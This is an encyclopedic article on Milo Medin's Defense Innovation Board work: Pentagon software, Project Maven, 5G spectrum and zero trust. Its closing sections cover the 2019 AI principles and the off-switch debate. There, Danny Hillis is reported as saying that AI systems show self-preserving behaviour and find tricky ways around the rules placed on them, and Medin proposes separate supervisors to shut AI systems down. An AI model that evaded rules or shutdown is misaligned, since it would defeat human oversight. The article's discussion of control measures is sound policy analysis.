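# Milo Medin, the Defense Innovation Board's AI Principles and Pentagon Technology

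## Milo Medin, the Defense Innovation Board and Project Maven, to 2018

Milo Medin is an American network engineer who was a Google vice president while he sat on the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside experts that advised the US Secretary of Defense. The board's best-known work is a set of five principles on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI), which it approved in October 2019. Medin worked on those principles and on the board's reports about software, 5G and network security. By then he had spent about three years telling Pentagon officials why they were slow to take up commercial technology. In the same period, Google took on work for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and then decided to give up the work.

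### From NASA to Google

Medin studied computer science at Berkeley while working part-time on defence programmes at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, according to Silicon Flatirons' biography, *Milo Medin*. At NASA's Ames Research Center he ran the NASA Science Internet, the agency's research network. He also managed the main West Coast exchange point, where the networks of the early Internet passed traffic to one another. Under him, the NASA network carried the first Internet connections to several countries around the Pacific and reached research stations in Greenland and Antarctica.

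He then went into consumer broadband. As co-founder and chief technology officer of Excite@Home, he worked with cable companies to help build the first large residential broadband service in the United States. He also helped develop DOCSIS, the standard that cable modems still use. His next company, M2Z Networks, sought to build a national wireless network. The University of Mississippi lists it as his last post before Google, which he joined in December 2010. He led Google Fiber in its first years, when it began selling gigabit connections to homes in several US cities, and later ran Google's work on wireless and radio spectrum. Google had a commercial interest in bands that government and private users share.

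Medin had built and run large networks before he joined the board, but his career included no AI research. Most of what he said on the board in the early years was about software, data and the price of computing.

### What the board was

Ash Carter, President Obama's last defence secretary, set up the board in the spring of 2016. *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019), a joint investigation by Fortune and ProPublica, reported that he worried the Pentagon's information technology was falling behind. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, became the board's chair.

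The board operated under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which governs outside committees that advise federal agencies. The Defense Innovation Advisory Board's *Charter* (2016), filed on 15 April under the board's first name, allowed at most 15 members, covered only their expenses, and ran for two years unless the Secretary renewed it. The Defense Innovation Board's amended *Charter* (2016), from December, shortened the name and raised the limit to 20 members. The estimated yearly operating cost rose from about $600,000 to $1.5 million.

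Members toured bases, laboratories and headquarters, and developed proposals in subcommittees. Richard Murray of the California Institute of Technology and Michael McQuade of the manufacturer United Technologies led the science and technology subcommittee. Subcommittees could not advise the Pentagon directly. They had to bring their proposals to the full board, which discussed and voted on them in open meetings about four times a year. A Pentagon employee called each meeting, approved the agenda and had to attend the entire meeting.

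The board's advice was not binding. Carter accepted three of its first eleven recommendations: a chief innovation officer, a push to recruit and train computer scientists, and a centre for AI and machine learning. His successor, James Mattis, took office in January 2017 and did his own review of the whole list. By July Mattis had passed the question of the innovation officer to his deputy, and Joshua Marcuse, the board's executive director, was reminding a public meeting that the board could make recommendations but not carry them out.

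Carter announced Medin's selection on 26 July 2016. New members had to complete Pentagon paperwork before their appointments took effect, so his formal start may have come later. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017) list him as a voting member in attendance on 9 January 2017. Evans's Pentagon photo caption in *Defense Innovation Board January 2018 Meeting* (2018) also calls him a "member". No official document from these years gives him a higher office on the board.

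### Ageing software and lost data

Staff wrote the board's minutes as summaries, so most of Medin's remarks survive only in paraphrase. They are specific all the same.

At the January 2017 meeting, Medin began with the age of military software. He told the board that major weapon systems, once mostly hardware, were now mostly software, which ages badly because people keep finding new flaws in it. Engineers had designed some systems to run in isolation, and once the military connected them to networks, only a firewall protected them. Board members had also found systems in the field that had known vulnerabilities and that no company still supported. Medin wanted specialists from the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command to attack such systems deliberately, a practice called penetration testing, as a normal part of their service life.

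Finding a flaw is of little use if only the original contractor can fix it, so Medin argued that the Pentagon should get the source code of the systems it buys, along with the build environment, meaning the tools that turn code into a working program. Government engineers could then fix bugs and connect one system to another without going back to the vendor for every small change. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, another board member, asked how realistic it was for the Pentagon to change a private company's program. Medin answered that nobody needs to understand every part of it, as long as they can modify the part that needs changing. The board adopted both proposals unanimously.

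At a meeting in July 2017, Mary Witkowski, a Google employee speaking as a member of the public, raised a different objection. She worried that wider access to source code would put it in the hands of people who might do harm with it. Medin had argued earlier in the meeting that access makes proper testing and security analysis possible. His argument only partly answers her concern, because access helps defenders find flaws sooner but the question of who else can see the code remains.

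In April 2017 the board debated whether the Pentagon should gather far more of its data and pool it. The geneticist Eric Lander asked whether a pool would give an enemy everything in one place, and Tyson brought up the burning of the Library of Alexandria. According to the meeting's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017), Medin called it a misconception that scattered data is safer. He argued that consolidated storage lets an organisation control who opens what, log every access and use the logs to spot intruders. Encrypting the data and splitting it across several sites makes it hard to steal. He thought the Pentagon focused on protecting data in transit and neglected data at rest. The biographer Walter Isaacson agreed but added that moving data to the cloud does not make it safe without those controls. Medin also proposed yearly targets for cutting the unit cost of computing, bandwidth and storage,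 as private companies do.

By July, Medin was more worried about data that the services never kept. Machine learning needs examples, and in Medin's view the services permanently lost training material every time a fighter or destroyer returned and they didn't save its sensor data. He asked for a way to extract this data without modifying the aircraft or ship. The same day, the board voted unanimously for a new approach to collecting and sharing data.

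The July session's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017) also contain Medin's fullest account of why the Pentagon bought software badly. He said its purchasing system existed to acquire hardware. On one Navy ship he had seen depth readings on Nixie tubes, glowing glass displays that were probably built in the 1950s or 1960s and still worked. The computer beside them, which handled manoeuvring and controls, had moved from Windows 98 to Windows XP only a few months before his visit. The Pentagon bought software on the same slow schedule as hardware, even though old hardware can work for decades while old software becomes a security risk. Medin put the wait for a new software-driven system at four to five years. Lieutenant Colonel Enrique Oti of the Air Force told the same meeting that the average was 105 months, nearly nine years, though the two men may have been measuring different things.

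Schmidt asked Medin whether he truly thought the problem could be solved. Medin said it absolutely could, with changes in technology, policy and personnel, and most of all with people in the purchasing offices who understand how software is made. "Process does not trump competence," he said. Schmidt quoted the phrase to Congress the following April as something an unnamed board colleague often said. The best evidence for Medin's view that day was a single successful project, described by Oti, who was in charge of it. Planners at an air operations centre in Qatar had been matching 40 to 50 tankers with as many as 300 fighters using a spreadsheet and a whiteboard. Six Air Force programmers, three of whom wrote software only in their spare time, worked with a private firm and had a replacement running within 120 days for about $1.5 million. Oti estimated that it paid for itself in a week.

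Medin had made some of the same points to a wider audience on 3 April 2017, at a Georgetown University panel that grew out of a course called "Hacking 4 Defense". Soraya Correa, the chief procurement officer of the Department of Homeland Security, had praised leaders with an appetite for failure. Medin was less forgiving, saying that everyone makes mistakes but "we shouldn't be making the same old mistakes", according to The Cipher Brief's *Hacking 4 Defense*. He granted that industry pays better than government, but thought the harder question was how to draw people into permanent careers in government security work, which involves problems that industry does not have.

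The panel also discussed AI. Medin distinguished general-purpose AI, which he said was "not just around the corner", from machine learning, which he thought the military should already be using in operations. In The Georgetown Voice's *Defense experts discuss innovation* (2017), he gave the example of a pilot who spends hours watching one building in case a person leaves it, a job he thought a computer could take over. General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted AI to help people decide faster and saw no need for systems that take a life. Medin's remark was about surveillance in general, and neither account of the panel connects it with Maven.

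Medin was more tentative about organisation than about technology. In January 2018 he led the board's discussion of a fast track for new technology, meant to get ideas across the "valley of death" between a proposal and its use in the field. He thought that sorting problems early would help, since some problems that look daunting are trivial for a computer. McQuade pointed out that organisations had been setting up rapid-capability offices for decades and that another might duplicate them. The *Open Meeting Minutes* (2018) record that Medin told the board the proposal was not yet specific enough to act on and did not ask for a vote.

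### Project Maven and the Google protest

The day after the Georgetown panel, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan of the Pentagon's intelligence office told the board that analysts could not keep up with the surveillance data being collected. The Air Force alone was collecting 22 terabytes a day, much of it from drones. Existing projects to automate the work had timelines of two to five years. Shanahan proposed to start with video from tactical drones used in counterterrorism and counterinsurgency, which he considered a manageable piece, and to deliver something useful within six months to a year. By July the effort was called Project Maven. Marcuse described it as the Pentagon's largest investment so far in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and said that some people from the board's teams, whom he did not name, sat on its executive steering group.

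Bandler and colleagues report that Google won a $17 million subcontract to help the military use image-recognition software to identify drone targets. Google described the software as flagging images for human review, for non-offensive purposes. The two descriptions differ less than they appear to, because an analyst who reviews a flagged image may be choosing what to strike. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that military leaders have since credited Maven with greatly shortening the time it takes to find and hit targets.

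Google's role became public in March 2018. More than 3,100 employees then signed a letter asking the company to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war. Employees who attended a staff meeting in April told Defense One that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, said the company was drafting ethical principles to guide such decisions (*Eric Schmidt Didn't Know That Google Was Working the Pentagon's AI Project*).

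At the start of June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A few days later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that ruled out designing or deploying AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This was less than the letter had asked for, since Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with the military in fields such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. Google withdrew the pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025.

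Schmidt told Defense One on 17 April that he had not known of Google's part in Maven until he read about it in the press. He said he and the two institutions had agreed that nobody could brief him on Alphabet's business with the Pentagon. He did know of Maven itself, because he had chaired the July 2017 meeting at which Marcuse described it. In testimony to a House committee the same day, given in a personal capacity, he called Maven the Pentagon's most successful effort to deliver AI (Schmidt, 2018, *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt*).

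Schmidt was speaking only about himself. The minutes of January, April and July 2017 and January 2018 record no comment by Medin on Maven, and no public statement by him about the project or the protest is known. It is also not known what he thought of the contract or when he learned of it.

### Adviser and supplier

Medin was thus advising the Pentagon while drawing a salary from one of its suppliers, which the law allowed on certain conditions. Outside members served as special government employees, a status for people who work for the government part-time or for a limited period. Federal committees may also seat "representative" members, who speak openly for an industry or interest group, but the Pentagon generally did not use them, according to the Department of Defense's *Membership Balance Plan*. The charter required members to give their own best judgment, "free from conflict of interest".

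Ethics law bars such members from taking part personally and substantially in matters that affect their financial interests, but a federal regulation lets advisory committee members advise on general policy that affects their employers, as long as it affects similar companies in the same way. Medin could therefore urge the Pentagon to change how it bought software, even though Google sold software, but he could not advise it on whether to give Google a contract.

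Critics thought these rules too weak for this board. Bandler and colleagues reported that three members worked directly or indirectly for Google and two for United Technologies, and that members with Google ties visited installations and met officials in sessions that no other company could attend. Roma Laster, the Pentagon employee responsible for the board's compliance, warned that such access could look like an unfair advantage. She wrote up one briefing at which Schmidt, told that Amazon supplied a project's cloud service, asked whether the officials had considered other providers. The Pentagon removed her from the board's staff in November 2017 and denied her grievance. A former official said her offence was insisting on the rules. The incidents she flagged concern Schmidt and Amazon's Jeff Bezos, whom Carter had also picked for the board, and are not evidence about Medin.

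In the board's defence, Mattis's former press secretary said that members could not do their job without access, and the Pentagon denied that Mattis had given Schmidt more freedom to travel than Carter had. The charter called for people who had led large companies or brought new technology into large organisations, and most such people have an employer or investments in the field. Senator Warren (2022), writing about Schmidt's investments, accepted that advisory boards can provide valuable advice but feared that, without strong oversight, they give members an unfair advantage in winning contracts and influencing policy.

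The defence holds up well for the advice Medin is known to have given in these years. Patching old software and hiring people who understand code would help the Pentagon whichever company it bought from. The defence is weaker for the board's recommendation of cheaper, more abundant computing, which became part of the argument for one large Pentagon cloud contract that Google was preparing to bid on in the spring of 2018. It is weakest for what members learned during private visits, because recusal from a vote cannot undo that. Schmidt's answer was the rule keeping him out of Alphabet's defence business. Whether Medin worked under a similar rule is not on record, and the board would soon advise the Pentagon on wireless networks and spectrum, his own field at Google.

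## The 2019 reports on software, 5G and military networks

On 3 April 2019 the board released a report by Medin and Gilman Louie on 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. Medin was by then Google's vice president of wireless services. Louie, a venture capitalist who advised the board, had been the first chief executive of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that the CIA and other agencies fund. The board voted at a Pentagon meeting to advance the report's recommendations, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *On 5G, Pentagon advisers recommend U.S. military share spectrum*.

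### The argument of the 5G report

Medin and Louie (2019) began *The 5G Ecosystem* by arguing from history that the country that first builds a new generation of networks sets the specifications for everyone else, and that its companies profit most. Europe led in 2G and Japan in 3G. The United States led in 4G because AT&T and Verizon built quickly, and American phones and apps then spread around the world. By 2019 China looked ready to do the same in 5G, with about 350,000 base stations that could run it, nearly ten times as many as the United States. This history supports their argument less than it seems to, because the lead changed hands with every generation, and the United States led in 4G after coming late to 3G. Losing 5G could hurt a country badly without determining who would lead in 6G.

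The engineering argument is stronger. A network's top speed depends largely on how much radio spectrum it can use at once. A 4G network could combine five 20 MHz channels, or 100 MHz in all, while 5G could combine five 100 MHz channels. Medin and Louie put the gain in speed at about twentyfold. The wider channels account for a factor of five, so the rest would have to come from better radios and antennas. 5G therefore needed hundreds of megahertz of new spectrum, which countries were looking for below 6 GHz ("sub-6"), mainly between 3 and 5 GHz, and above about 24 GHz ("millimeter wave").

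Millimeter wave has far more unused spectrum and can carry more data, but its signals fade quickly and are blocked by walls, leaves and human bodies. The area a base station covers grows with the square of its range, so if the signal reaches half as far, the operator needs about four times as many stations. The research firm MoffettNathanson found that after six months, Verizon's roughly 150 millimeter-wave sites in Sacramento could serve only about 6% of homes in the areas it examined, even though Verizon had picked dense neighbourhoods and was serving fixed receivers, which are easier to reach than moving phones.

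The board based its national estimate on a preliminary study that Google ran for it. Google modelled both kinds of transmitter on the same 72,735 existing towers and rooftops and calculated how many Americans would get a given speed at the edge of coverage.

| Band modelled | Spectrum used | Population covered at 100 megabits per second | Population covered at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
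| 28 GHz (millimeter wave) | 425 MHz | 11.6% | 3.9% |
| 3.4 GHz (sub-6) | 250 MHz | 57.4% | 21.2% |

Sub-6 reached about five times as many people with less spectrum. The model allowed for foliage but not for people and vehicles, an omission that favours millimeter wave. Google also estimated that reaching 72% of the population at the lower speed with millimeter wave would take about 13 million transmitters on utility poles and cost $400 billion, or about $31,000 per transmitter. AT&T and Verizon together already owed about $295 billion. The report's central numbers came from Medin's employer. Medin and Louie disclosed that Google had done the study, and the Sacramento result, from an outside firm, supports the same conclusion.

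US carriers had turned to millimeter wave because it was available, while federal agencies, above all the Pentagon, held most of the 3 and 4 GHz spectrum that other countries were using for 5G. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates commercial spectrum, auctioned licences at 28 GHz in late 2018 and at 24 GHz in March 2019. Air University scholars quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine had also favoured the high bands, writing in 2018 that millimeter wave would be critical "in all warfighting domains". Medin and Louie accepted that it had military uses, partly because its narrow beams are harder to intercept, but did not think it could carry a national network.

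They also argued that "it is impossible to lead in the 5G field without followers". Manufacturers design chips, phones and base stations for the bands that most of their customers use. If the rest of the world built in sub-6, American carriers would buy from a small, expensive market while Huawei and other Chinese suppliers grew. The US market was too small for a domestic ban on Chinese equipment to stop this. Western suppliers would sell less, spend less on research and fall further behind. American forces abroad would then have to use networks full of Chinese parts, whatever band the carriers used at home.

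That gave the Pentagon a reason to open its own sub-6 spectrum. Moving existing users out of a band typically took about ten years, and arranging to share one had taken more than five. The main precedent for sharing was the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), a band near 3.5 GHz where the Navy operates radars. The Navy has first claim on it, companies that buy priority licences come next, and other users can use what is left. An automated database assigns frequencies and moves commercial users off any that the Navy needs.

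Pentagon officials worried that commercial users would crowd the military's bands and degrade its systems. Medin and Louie replied that military traffic could "hide in plain sight" among civilian signals, and that an enemy using the same band might hesitate to jam it. The claim about jamming is speculative, since an attacker could jam one area and keep using the band elsewhere.

The report made four recommendations:

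1. The Pentagon should plan which sub-6 bands to share, how much of them and how soon, and both it and the FCC should put sub-6 ahead of millimeter wave. It should look first at bands China already used, because chips for them existed and adding a new band to a phone takes about two years.
2. The Pentagon should prepare for a "post-Western" wireless world by assuming that any network may be compromised. It should also keep large amounts of data flowing at all times, so that a surge in traffic does not give away an operation.
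3. The Pentagon should press for trade rules that punish insecure products, such as a 75% tariff on goods from any country found to contain backdoors or serious security flaws.
4. The fourth recommendation is classified.

Under the first recommendation, Medin and Louie wrote that they were not proposing to evict military systems or share all military spectrum.

### Google's interest, and the authors' reply

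Ten weeks before the report came out, Google had also argued for sharing in a filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which manages the government's spectrum. The filing asked for a national strategy built on automated sharing and singled out 3.45 to 3.55 GHz, a band used mainly by military radars, as having "particular promise if paired with CBRS spectrum" (Google, 2019). Two of Medin's colleagues signed it. Google later began running one of the databases that coordinate CBRS. More sharing on the CBRS model would increase demand for such databases, which carriers with exclusive licences would have little need for.

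In 2022 the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Hidden Influence Over US Defense Spending* cited the Medin–Louie paper and noted that Alphabet stood to benefit significantly from 5G, as did Schmidt, who still held millions of Alphabet shares. Bloom (2019), in *A post-Western wireless ecosystem*, also noted Medin and Louie's ties to industry, but he welcomed the proposal to share sub-6 spectrum because it could connect larger areas. He thought the recommendation on trade rules was obvious enough, but it seemed hypocritical to him because Western security agencies look for ways to plant and exploit security flaws themselves.

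The broad objection is not very damaging, because almost every internet company gains from faster networks and the ethics rules allowed board members to give such general policy advice. The choice between sharing a band and clearing it is more awkward, because few companies had Google's stake in it. The report's evidence was also weakest on this point. It relied mainly on CBRS, which had taken years and had not yet opened for full commercial service. None of this shows that Medin shaped the advice to suit Google, but an independent estimate of how long sharing would take and what it would cost would have made the case more convincing.

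By early 2020 the carriers wanted sub-6 spectrum too, and some in the industry cited the report to argue that the Pentagon should leave its bands. In *Clearing the Air on 5G*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, Medin and Louie (2020) rightly protested that many people were citing the report incorrectly. They added that the Pentagon would need five to ten years and billions of dollars to find new frequencies, test its systems on them and replace equipment, while sharing could take two to three years and cost millions. The military already shared spectrum overseas, where American rules do not apply.

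Two to three years was optimistic, since they had written in their own report that CBRS took more than five. They expected to move faster by applying the lessons of CBRS and by coordinating users based on their usual patterns of activity instead of writing fixed rules for every military system. The article did not discuss Google's stake in spectrum sharing, though its author note listed Medin's job at the company.

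### The 3 GHz band since 2020

The United States followed their advice on the band more fully than their advice on sharing. In an auction that ended in January 2022, bidders offered about $22.5 billion for 3.45 to 3.55 GHz, the band Google had hoped to pair with CBRS. The winners must coordinate with the military around certain sites, but they hold exclusive licences and do not use a CBRS-style database.

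Medin and Louie had also suggested sharing the C-band, a stretch of satellite spectrum just above CBRS, to bring fixed broadband to rural areas. The FCC instead moved satellite operators out of the lower part and sold it for mobile service. In June 2026 it announced plans to do the same with another 160 MHz, from 3.98 to 4.14 GHz (Brome, 2026, *FCC Announces Upper C-Band Spectrum Auction*). The auction is due in 2027, but the largest markets will not get service before December 2030. That delay fits Medin and Louie's warning that clearing a band is slow, although the FCC evidently thought the wait worthwhile.

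The military has kept more of its spectrum just below 3.45 GHz. In a July 2025 budget law, Congress ordered the FCC to auction more spectrum but excluded 3.1 to 3.45 GHz. Demand for the spectrum available to carriers remains strong. Neenan (2026) reports in *AT&T Looking to Lease More 3.45 GHz Spectrum* that AT&T was seeking these leases in September 2026. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said planned auctions could raise $100 billion.

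### Software Is Never Done

A month after the 5G report, the board published a study of military software that Congress had ordered. McQuade and Murray led the study, and the other four members were Medin, Louie, Jennifer Pahlka (the founder of the civic technology group Code for America) and Trae Stephens (a co-founder of the defence company Anduril). One of its ten main recommendations was that the Pentagon should get the source code and development tools for software written specially for it. This closely matches what Medin had told the board in January 2017, though the study does not credit particular passages to individual members. The board approved a revised version of the recommendation in October 2019, after feedback.

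In *Software Is Never Done*, McQuade, Murray and colleagues (2019) argued that the Pentagon should judge software projects above all by how fast they deliver. Most projects spent years drawing up requirements, then chose a contractor, then built what the requirements listed. By the time the software arrived, its users often needed something else. Small, frequent releases let programmers find mistakes while they are still cheap to fix. The study recommended delivering a first version to users within six months and improvements every three months after that.

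The study's summary also states that "faster is more secure." Fixing a known flaw quickly does improve security, but a rushed release can introduce a new one. McQuade and colleagues allowed for this risk by calling for extensive testing before use in the highest-stakes software, such as code that runs an aircraft engine or tracks a target.

*Software Is Never Done* recommended a separate acquisition pathway, so that software would no longer have to follow procedures meant for ships and aircraft, and a new budget category. Congress funds research, production and maintenance separately, a system that Pentagon staff call the "color of money". The division makes sense for a tank, which engineers design, a factory builds and mechanics repair. It makes much less sense for software, because the same programmers may fix old code and write new features in the same week. A single budget item would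 let managers pay for both without deciding which was which. Congress also uses the separate categories to track spending, so the study included a new format for reporting software budgets.

McQuade and colleagues admitted that a Defense Science Board study had said much of this in 1987, with little result. This time the Pentagon acted on much of it. By October 2019 Jeff Boleng, who had directed the later stages of the new study, was briefing the board on work towards the pathway and the budget category. The Pentagon issued formal rules for the pathway in October 2020, and in March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the preferred route for software in business systems and weapons. The budget category has moved more slowly. Congress let selected programmes try it from fiscal year 2021, and the Pentagon's 2026 budget request still listed it as a set of pilot programmes.

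### Command networks and zero trust

Medin's other work that year dealt with the military's own networks. In July 2019 he told the board that its science and technology subcommittee was writing recommendations on a "battle network", and that members would discuss it the next day in a closed session with Pentagon leaders and commercial network suppliers. On 31 October he and Mark Sirangelo, a former space industry executive, presented the results, which the board approved unanimously. According to the board's minutes, they concentrated on organisational silos and on what commercial technology could already do.

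In *Fully Networked Command, Control, and Communications (FNC3) Recommendations*, Medin and Sirangelo blamed much of the trouble on how the Pentagon bought its networks. Each organisation considered only its own near-term needs, so the resulting networks duplicated one another, ran close to full capacity and often could not exchange data. Medin and Sirangelo recommended using software to keep users' work separate, so that several users can share the same hardware, and central control, which can send urgent messages first. They also wanted one office to set a network strategy for the entire Pentagon and another to keep up with commercial products.

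They expected resistance, because the owners of existing networks would have to give up some control over capacity. They answered that better management would leave enough room for a surge in demand. The recommendations are much less detailed than the 5G report and contain no costs or deadlines. The commercial office would also have given suppliers, including Google, a regular way to show their products to the Pentagon. In 2020 the Department of Defense's *DoD Command, Control, and Communications (C3) Modernization Strategy* set out to replace "stove-piped solutions" with a highly connected system. Its goal is much the same, but it is not clear that the board's advice influenced it.

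The network recommendations also included zero trust, a security approach the board had examined in a separate paper that July. DelBene, Medin and Murray (2019), in *The Road to Zero Trust (Security)*, compared older networks to a house where people lock the front door and leave the rooms open, and modern networks to an apartment building where so many people come and go that each tenant needs a lock. A zero trust system is designed on the assumption that an intruder may already be inside. Before it gives a user access to an application, it checks who the user is, whether the device is healthy and whether the user's role requires access. The paper's reading list included Google's papers on BeyondCorp, the company's version of the design.

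The paper's boldest claim is that these rules would have stopped Edward Snowden from taking such a broad range of documents from the National Security Agency. They might well have limited what he could reach. But Snowden was a system administrator, and a zero trust network still needs administrators, so the outcome would have depended on how narrowly the agency defined that job. DelBene and colleagues were more cautious about implementation, advising the Pentagon to start with a few widely used applications and build on the identity cards its staff already carried.

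Medin says he co-authored the zero trust papers, but his colleagues presented them. Kurt DelBene, a Microsoft executive, introduced the July paper, which the board approved by ten votes to none. Murray presented the recommendations that followed in October, and Medin joined the discussion before another unanimous vote. Lopez (2022) reported in *DOD Releases Path to Cyber Security Through Zero Trust Architecture* that the Pentagon published its own zero trust strategy in November 2022, with a five-year plan to carry it out.

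## The 2019 AI principles and Medin's case for an off switch

In July 2018, the month after Google told its staff that it would let the Project Maven contract lapse, the Pentagon asked the board to propose ethical principles for its use of AI. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, directly connected the two events, writing that Pentagon leaders needed Silicon Valley's engineers, feared more protests like the one at Google, and wanted to show that they took ethics seriously. The board put it more gently, but its reasons also included building trust outside the Pentagon and improving relations with universities and companies.

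### How the board wrote them

The project took 15 months and produced a short report, the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, and a much longer supporting document explaining the board's reasoning and describing the process. Schmidt gave the job to the science and technology subcommittee. In August 2018 the Pentagon formed a working group to help, with members from about 25 organisations and officials from partner countries. The group met every month.

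The subcommittee held closed sessions with outside experts at Harvard in January 2019, Carnegie Mellon in March and Stanford in April. It planned a public hearing to go with each, but had to cancel the one at Harvard because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes notices of such meetings. The experts included Klare, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Dario Amodei, then research director of OpenAI. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, each sent an adviser. At the Stanford hearing, Mira Lane, Microsoft's director of ethics and society, urged the board to consider how AI would affect soldiers' lives, according to VentureBeat's *The U.S. military wants your opinion on AI ethics*. In all, the board consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments.

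More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians who would have to work under the principles also cross-examined a draft. The board held a classified "red team" session, in which participants look for weaknesses, and a tabletop exercise that applied the principles to realistic policy scenarios. It published transcripts of the public hearings but did not say what the officers had objected to, only that their comments helped it avoid "compromising mission effectiveness". Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the principles changed at that stage. The board started with 25 principles and ended with five, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*.

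McQuade led the board's discussion of the principles. The board brought in Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons, who wrote the supporting document with members of the subcommittee. A later biography calls Medin a co-author of the principles, but the board's account of the drafting names only Roff, so his share of the text is unknown. On 31 October 2019, he took part in the board's debate and then explained the result to reporters.

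### What the principles ask of an engineer

The five principles hold that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply to office software as well as weapons.

"Responsible" means that people exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" over AI systems and answer for what those systems do. The board spread this duty across everyone who designs, buys or tests a system, the commanders who use it, and the state that fields it. Commanders can only answer for informed decisions, so engineers have to build systems whose behaviour operators can follow, and the military has to train people to use them. The board also noted that the government covers some suppliers' liability for harm to third parties, which may encourage those suppliers to take more risks.

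To make a system equitable, engineers have to look for unintended bias that could harm people. The board avoided the word "fair" because the Pentagon wants an unfair advantage over its enemies, and it accepted deliberate bias, such as tuning a system to pick out combatants and spare civilians. It expected the principle to matter most outside combat, where, for example, a model trained on old promotion records might repeat any prejudice that had shaped them. The board's expectation looks too narrow. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) pointed out that the same kind of error could lead a military system to classify civilians as targets.

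Traceability mostly means keeping records. Engineers should document where training data came from and why it was collected, log who uses a system and for what, and keep enough data to review its behaviour after a mission. If a system keeps learning in the field, nobody can trace everything it has learned from, so the board suggested testing it automatically with hypothetical cases and keeping the results. It also warned that small devices at the front may lack room to store much data, a problem similar to the one Medin had raised in 2017 about aircraft and ships that returned without their sensor records.

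A reliable system has a defined job and setting, which the board called its "domain of use", and engineers keep testing it there as long as it is in service. But the board admitted that existing tests are insufficient for some kinds of machine learning and that testing every interaction between linked systems may be impossible.

The board added twelve recommendations for putting the principles into effect, none with a deadline. Several concern research and training. The three most likely to change an engineer's work are a senior steering committee, reporting to the deputy secretary, to check that AI projects follow the principles; better testing, along the lines of the board's software study; and a taxonomy of AI uses by ethical, safety and legal risk. The Pentagon could use the taxonomy to adopt mature technology quickly for low-risk jobs and reserve its closest scrutiny for the rest.

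### The word "human"

The governable principle covers problems that testing has missed. It took up most of the board's debate on 31 October, at a Georgetown University meeting that five of the twelve voting members joined by phone. According to the minutes, the discussion "swirled around the 'off switch question'", and technical problems made it harder to follow.

Under the draft, AI systems would be able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended escalatory or other behavior". The sentence doesn't mention a person, so read literally, it leaves the switching off to the AI.

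Danny Hillis, a computer designer who co-founded the company Applied Invention, wanted the principles to be unambiguous about an off switch that a person could press, according to VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon*. He told the board that AI systems can develop behaviour their designers did not predict, and that some of it is "kind of self-preserving". When he tried to govern such systems himself, they found "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them", as CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, quoted him. Later research has confirmed his warning that learned systems exploit loopholes in their rules.

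The board changed the text to call for the ability "for human or automated disengagement or deactivation of deployed systems", and then approved all five principles unanimously. Medin told reporters that the earlier wording had also allowed for a human, but that Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there". Medin's account understates the change, because the draft could have left a faulty system to monitor itself. Hillis still did not get quite what he wanted, because the approved text says "or", so a system with an automatic cut-off and no button for a person would comply. McQuade confirmed that the language does not specify whether a person, ordinary software or another AI controls the switch. The Pentagon altered the wording again when it adopted the principles in 2020.

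The board also did not ask for an off switch on every system. In a footnote, it considered whether people should be able to disable an AI system completely. It answered that the Pentagon already has weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a higher standard for AI could constrain the military. Niewood (2019), in *MITRE Statement to the Defense Innovation Board’s Project on AI Principles*, had similarly noted on behalf of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, that many air-to-air missiles find their own aimpoint only after launch. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Urged to Create Off Switch for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was therefore accurate about the board's general aim but overstated how far the requirement went.

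The comparison with existing weapons is reasonable for a missile that flies for a few minutes, but much weaker for a machine that patrols for weeks and keeps learning. The board conceded in the same footnote that concerns about AI evolving to disobey commands "are not unreasonable". A shutoff timer might have satisfied both sides. The Pentagon's law of war manual, which the board quoted in an appendix, already mentions building weapons that deactivate themselves after a set period. A timer would work even on a weapon that nobody can recall, because it needs no radio link.

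### Medin's supervisor

Medin emphasized automatic shutdown. He said the Pentagon should be able to detect problems and "turn them off through an automated system", which need not be AI. According to Breaking Defense, which spelled his name "Medlin", he suggested that conventional software with fixed if-then rules could monitor a more intelligent but less predictable AI. In some cases, hardware could make the forbidden action physically impossible. The reporter gave the example of interrupter gear on early fighter planes, which kept the machine gun from firing while a propeller blade was in the way.

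Medin told Federal News Network and other reporters that the off switch would look much like what government and industry already do with standard computer systems. He said engineers decide what a system is never supposed to do, then add separate hardware or a dedicated processor "just to make sure that the software never, ever does that".

A simple supervisor is attractive because engineers can test it thoroughly even if they cannot do the same for the system it monitors. It also addresses part of Hillis's worry, since a learning system may well find a way around a rule that exists only in its own software or training, and a rule on a separate processor that the system cannot alter is much harder to get around.

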